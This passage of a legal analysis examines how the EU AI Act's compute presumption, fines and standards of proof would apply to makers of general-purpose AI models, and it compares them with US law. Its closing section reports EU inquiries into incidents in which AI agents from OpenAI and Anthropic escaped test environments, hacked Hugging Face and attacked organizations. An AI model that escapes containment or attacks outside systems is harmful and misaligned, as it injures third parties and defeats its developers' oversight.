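Saul Levmore's "Conjunction and Aggregation" (2001) finds part of the answer in the need for jurors to agree. If every juror has to be convinced of each element, the average juror's confidence in each one is probably well above 50 percent. This helps less where a verdict doesn't have to be unanimous, as in a California civil trial, or where a judge decides alone.

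In an AI case, the easiest solution is better evidence on the element that good records can settle. If the developer's logs made the compute element 97 percent likely, and the other two elements were 70 and 90 percent likely, the whole case would be 61 percent likely. Legislators can also reduce the number of conditions. In a federal case about stolen weights, the government would have to prove only that the model was covered and that someone took the weights. If these facts were independent and each 70 percent likely, the case would be 49 percent likely. California's version also requires an injury and a link between the injury and the theft, which would reduce the figure to 24 percent if each fact were again 70 percent likely.

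## How does European Union law establish the same facts?

The European Union's AI Act makes it fairly easy for the European Commission to treat a model as covered, but harder to fine the company that made it. Once training compute passes 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable, and the company has to argue otherwise. For a fine to survive in court, though, the Commission would probably need evidence that leaves the judges with no serious doubt.

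### The 10^25 presumption

The Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No log records whether a model has such capabilities, so the Act presumes that it does if the compute used to train it exceeds a threshold. That threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations on July 27, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

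Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company approaching the threshold should estimate its total compute before the main training run starts. An annex explains how to calculate it. If the estimate is above 10^25, the company has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission, and the notice must give the figure to two significant digits. If the estimate is below, the company must keep checking, because later fine-tuning counts toward the same model and could push the total over the threshold.

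The presumption doesn't help the Commission prove how much compute a company used. Suppose a company calculates 0.9 × 10^25 operations and sends no notice, while officials suspect 1.2 × 10^25. The notification rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page don't require the company to disprove the officials' figure. The Commission would have to prove that figure before fining the company for failing to notify. The company would bear a burden of proof only after that, and it would concern what the figure implies about the model.

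That burden also gives a company an opportunity that the American compute thresholds don't offer. With its notice, it can submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The evidence suggested in the guidelines includes benchmark results, the model's design and size, and details of the training data. Under the guidelines, officials should also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company at 1.2 × 10^25 should have an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25.

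A company cannot cite safety measures to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses that risk, and the company must keep managing it.

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it rejects them, it must first let the company see the file and comment on a draft, and it must give reasons. If it accepts them, the duties end when it notifies the company of its decision. A company whose model never had high-impact capabilities could therefore, on the Commission's reading, still owe the duties for several months. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court might well decide that such a model never came under those duties.

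### TikTok's attempt to rebut a presumption

The guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The phrase comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. It presumes a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties toward competitors and users, if it passes certain size thresholds. These include a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

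The Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance met the thresholds but argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China, that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram rather than an established power. It also said that TikTok's users commonly used rival platforms.

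The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in *ByteDance v Commission* (2024). It held that ByteDance had to cast doubt on the presumptions with a high degree of plausibility and had failed to do so. ByteDance's global value showed that it had the money to compete in Europe, whatever it earned there. TikTok had grown quickly to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, and young people spent especially long on it. ByteDance appealed, but under the judgment, a reasonable alternative account of a company's position is not enough to rebut the presumptions.

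The same test may not be appropriate for AI. Under the Digital Markets Act, it only determines whether a company's arguments are strong enough for the Commission to open a market investigation and examine them fully. The AI Act has no second stage, so the test would decide the matter. An AI company could also point out that Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't contain the word "manifestly".

Article 52 may be no easier for companies, however, because it lets the Commission reject arguments if the company hasn't "demonstrated" that its model presents no systemic risk. Proving that a model presents no such risk is harder than casting serious doubt on a presumption. The guidelines' test could therefore help a company whose benchmark scores are well below the leaders', even if nobody can rule out that its model has some unusual ability.

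### Users, and models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, part of which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include benchmarks, the tools a model can use and the number of registered end users.

| Figure | Effect under the AI Act and the guidelines |
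|---|---|
| 10^23 operations, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | Suggests that the model is general-purpose, unless it performs only a narrow range of tasks |
| 10^25 operations | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the company can try to rebut |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Creates a presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market, one of the criteria for designation |
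| Registered end users | Counts toward designation, with no fixed number |

Registered users are easier to count than the visitors in California's AI Transparency Act because each has an account, but the total can still be unclear. If 12,000 businesses have accounts but 2,500 of those are branches of the same few companies, the total could be 12,000 or close to 9,500. Businesses that reach the model through a cloud company might not be registered with its developer. Zalando lost in the General Court because it couldn't separate its own customers from those of outside sellers, which suggests that the court would show little leniency to a developer with muddled records.

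A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it needs new reasons. Its duties begin when it learns of the designation, except that for a model above 10^25 operations they begin automatically when the model meets the test.

User numbers can also decide who enforces the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the Commission's AI Office in charge of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform, the category Zalando tried to avoid.

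The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold. Unlike American officials under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

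### Why the EU has no trio of standards

American judges need a short formula for each standard because they have to instruct juries. EU courts have no juries, and much of their approach to evidence comes from continental Europe, where judges weigh evidence freely and ask whether it convinces them. Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin, in "A Comparative View of Standards of Proof" (2002), found that courts in countries such as France and Germany expect about the same degree of conviction in civil cases as in criminal ones.

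The closest guide to fines under the AI Act is EU competition law, under which the Commission has fined companies for decades. The Commission must produce "sufficiently precise and consistent" evidence of the infringement. Each document doesn't have to meet that test, as long as the evidence as a whole does. If the judges still have a doubt, they must give the company the benefit of it. In *Dresdner Bank v Commission* (2006), the General Court applied this rule and annulled fines on German banks that the Commission had accused of fixing charges for exchanging currency.

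When the Commission's case consists only of companies behaving alike, a company can defeat it by offering another plausible explanation for the behavior. If documents record an agreement, another explanation is not enough, and the company has to challenge the documents.

These rules would change the result in a close compute case. If an outside estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 operations left a 67 percent chance that the true figure was over the threshold, a regulator would win under the American civil standard. In the EU, the company could offer the plausible explanation that its chips sat idle part of the time, and the Commission would probably lose. If the company's own logs showed 1.2 × 10^25, that explanation would not help it.

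The EU courts sometimes use something like the American civil standard. The General Court had required the Commission to show a "strong probability" that a proposed merger of two British mobile networks would harm competition. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that "more likely than not" was enough. A merger decision is a forecast and doesn't punish anyone. Designating a model under Annex XIII is closer to a merger decision than to a cartel fine, so a court might accept the lower standard for the designation and insist on firmer evidence for a fine.

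### How the Commission imposes a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine for companies that make general-purpose AI models as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

To fine a company, the Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. SB 53's penalty has no such general requirement. A company that carefully estimated 0.9 × 10^25 operations, when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25, would have a good defense, especially as the guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent. A company that left out reinforcement learning because it hadn't read the guidelines would not have a good defense. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of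 Justice held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it knew.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission got the power to impose these fines. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, enforcement begins a year later for models that were on the market before August 2025.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the procedure. The European Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the evidence, though some confidential documents may go only to its outside lawyers and experts. The regulation states no standard of proof for the final decision, so the courts will have to supply one.

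European Union law does state a standard of proof for emergencies. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, even before it opens proceedings. This means the evidence points to an infringement at first sight, which is much less than the Commission would need for a fine and resembles the "adequate evidence" standard in the FRONTIER Act. A company might argue that a procedural regulation can't create such a drastic power, but the Commission could reply that the AI Act already lets it ask companies to restrict or withdraw a model.

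The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, with extra time if a case goes to court. A company that deletes its compute logs after a year therefore risks needing them in a later case.

The Act deals with missing evidence mainly by punishing companies that withhold it. A company that ignores a formal request for information, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined up to the same maximum as for the infringement itself. The Commission therefore has less reason than an American regulator to rely on outside estimates. Companies keep a limited right to silence. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents and factual answers but can't force a company to admit an infringement. Under that rule, the Commission could ask for the number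 of operations but not for an explanation of why the company had broken the law.

The company can then go to court. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, substituting their own view of the amount for the Commission's. They have less freedom on whether there was an infringement, because they review the lawfulness of the decision and can't build a new case. They must still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. This is stricter than the American test of whether a reasonable mind could have accepted the evidence, though courts defer more to the Commission on complex technical judgments. A count of operations should get close scrutiny, while a finding that a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models may get less.

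### Are these fines criminal?

The European Court of Human Rights enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives anyone facing a criminal charge a presumption of innocence and other protections. The EU hasn't joined the Convention, but its own Charter of Fundamental Rights contains corresponding rights with the same meaning. The human rights court decides for itself whether a charge is criminal, using three criteria from *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about soldiers whom the Dutch army had disciplined. The criteria are the label in domestic law, the nature of the offense, and the severity of the possible penalty. The court gives the label little weight if either of the other criteria clearly indicates a crime. In *Engel*, it treated charges that could bring months in a disciplinary unit as criminal, but not a charge that brought two days of arrest.

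A small penalty can count as criminal if its purpose is to punish. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), a man had to pay a surcharge of about €300 because of errors in his tax returns. The court held that the surcharge was criminal under the Convention because it was meant to deter and punish rather than to compensate the state. It would almost certainly have been civil under the American test, which requires "the clearest proof" before a court overrides the legislature's decision to label a penalty civil.

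The Italian competition authority's €6 million fine on Menarini, a maker of diabetes tests, was criminal in the same sense. On that reasoning, AI Act fines very probably are too, since they can be far larger and Article 101 requires them to be "dissuasive". An opponent could argue that the Act regulates a small group of specialist companies, much as a professional body disciplines its members, and that its goal is safe models. That argument has some weight under the second criterion, but it is hard to win on the third because fines could reach hundreds of millions of euros.

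Calling a fine criminal changes less in Europe than in the United States. In *Jussila*, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished the "hard core" of criminal law from other penalties, such as tax surcharges and competition fines, to which the protections for criminal defendants don't apply with full force. The Finnish taxpayer lost because the court thought his case could be decided fairly on paper. In *Menarini* (2011), the court accepted that the competition authority could investigate, accuse and fine the company, as long as an independent court could then fully review the decision. One judge dissented because he thought the Italian courts had deferred too much to the authority's technical assessments. European law thus has something like the middle category between civil and criminal law that Kenneth Mann proposed for the United States.

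An AI company could repeat the dissenting judge's complaint about the Commission, particularly in a dispute over capabilities. The Court of Justice has answered that complaint in competition cases by holding that judges can't use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review. A company fined over a count of operations would struggle to show that such a review was inadequate.

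### Can the law presume that a model is dangerous?

If the fines are criminal in the European sense, the 10^25 presumption has to be compatible with the presumption of innocence. The leading case is *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food from Africa and left with a trunk containing 10 kilograms of cannabis. The French courts eventually acquitted him of importing drugs, because there was reasonable doubt about what he knew, but convicted him of a customs offense. French law presumed that a person who brought prohibited goods through customs was responsible for them. The human rights court found no violation, because the French courts had considered his explanation and hadn't applied the presumption automatically. It said the law may use presumptions if it keeps them "within reasonable limits", taking account of what is at stake and preserving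 the rights of the defense.

There is a good case that the compute presumption is lawful. It only triggers duties, so the Commission still has to prove that the company neglected them. The company knows its model best and can submit its evidence at the start, and a court can review the Commission's decision. In *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice accepted a presumption that a parent company controls a subsidiary it almost entirely owns, and said a presumption can be acceptable even if it is hard to rebut. But it annulled the decision against Elf because the Commission hadn't properly explained why it rejected the company's arguments. An AI company would also be entitled to a proper explanation if the Commission rejected its arguments.

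The argument against the presumption has become stronger as models have improved. A presumption is easier to defend if the presumed fact is usually true. The Act's preamble, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that group changes while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. If 40 models passed the threshold and only ten matched the leaders, the presumption would be wrong about the other 30, and a company would have to call it manifestly into question to escape it.

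One of those 30 companies might not assess systemic risks because it honestly believes that its model is ordinary. If its benchmark scores leave the evidence evenly balanced on whether the model has the capabilities that the duty depends on, the Commission would reject its arguments and could fine it, even though nobody had shown that the model was more likely than not to have them. Judges who must give a company the benefit of the doubt would have trouble upholding that fine without relying on the presumption for one of the facts that made the conduct unlawful.

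The presumption will probably survive as a way to classify models, and a court is more likely to object to a fine that rests on it. The Commission could avoid the problem by raising the threshold. It could also limit fines to companies that failed to notify it or continued to ignore their duties after it had rejected their arguments, since by then they knew the duties applied to them.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

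The first cases may be about something other than compute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to makers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organizations. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission received the companies' replies on November 24.

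Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not publicly accused either company of an infringement.

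The main legal question is whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that it doesn't, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies could argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A model reaches the market when a company supplies it for use in the course of business, and breaking into someone's computers doesn't count as supplying them with a model.

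The Commission's best reply comes from its own guidelines, in which it says that a model's life begins with the main training run and that it expects the company to assess risks from then on. This reply works well if the escaped model was an early version of one the company later released in the EU, but badly if the company never released it. The Commission would then need the companies' records to show which model was running in each test, what happened to it afterwards, and whether the company was at least negligent about the danger.
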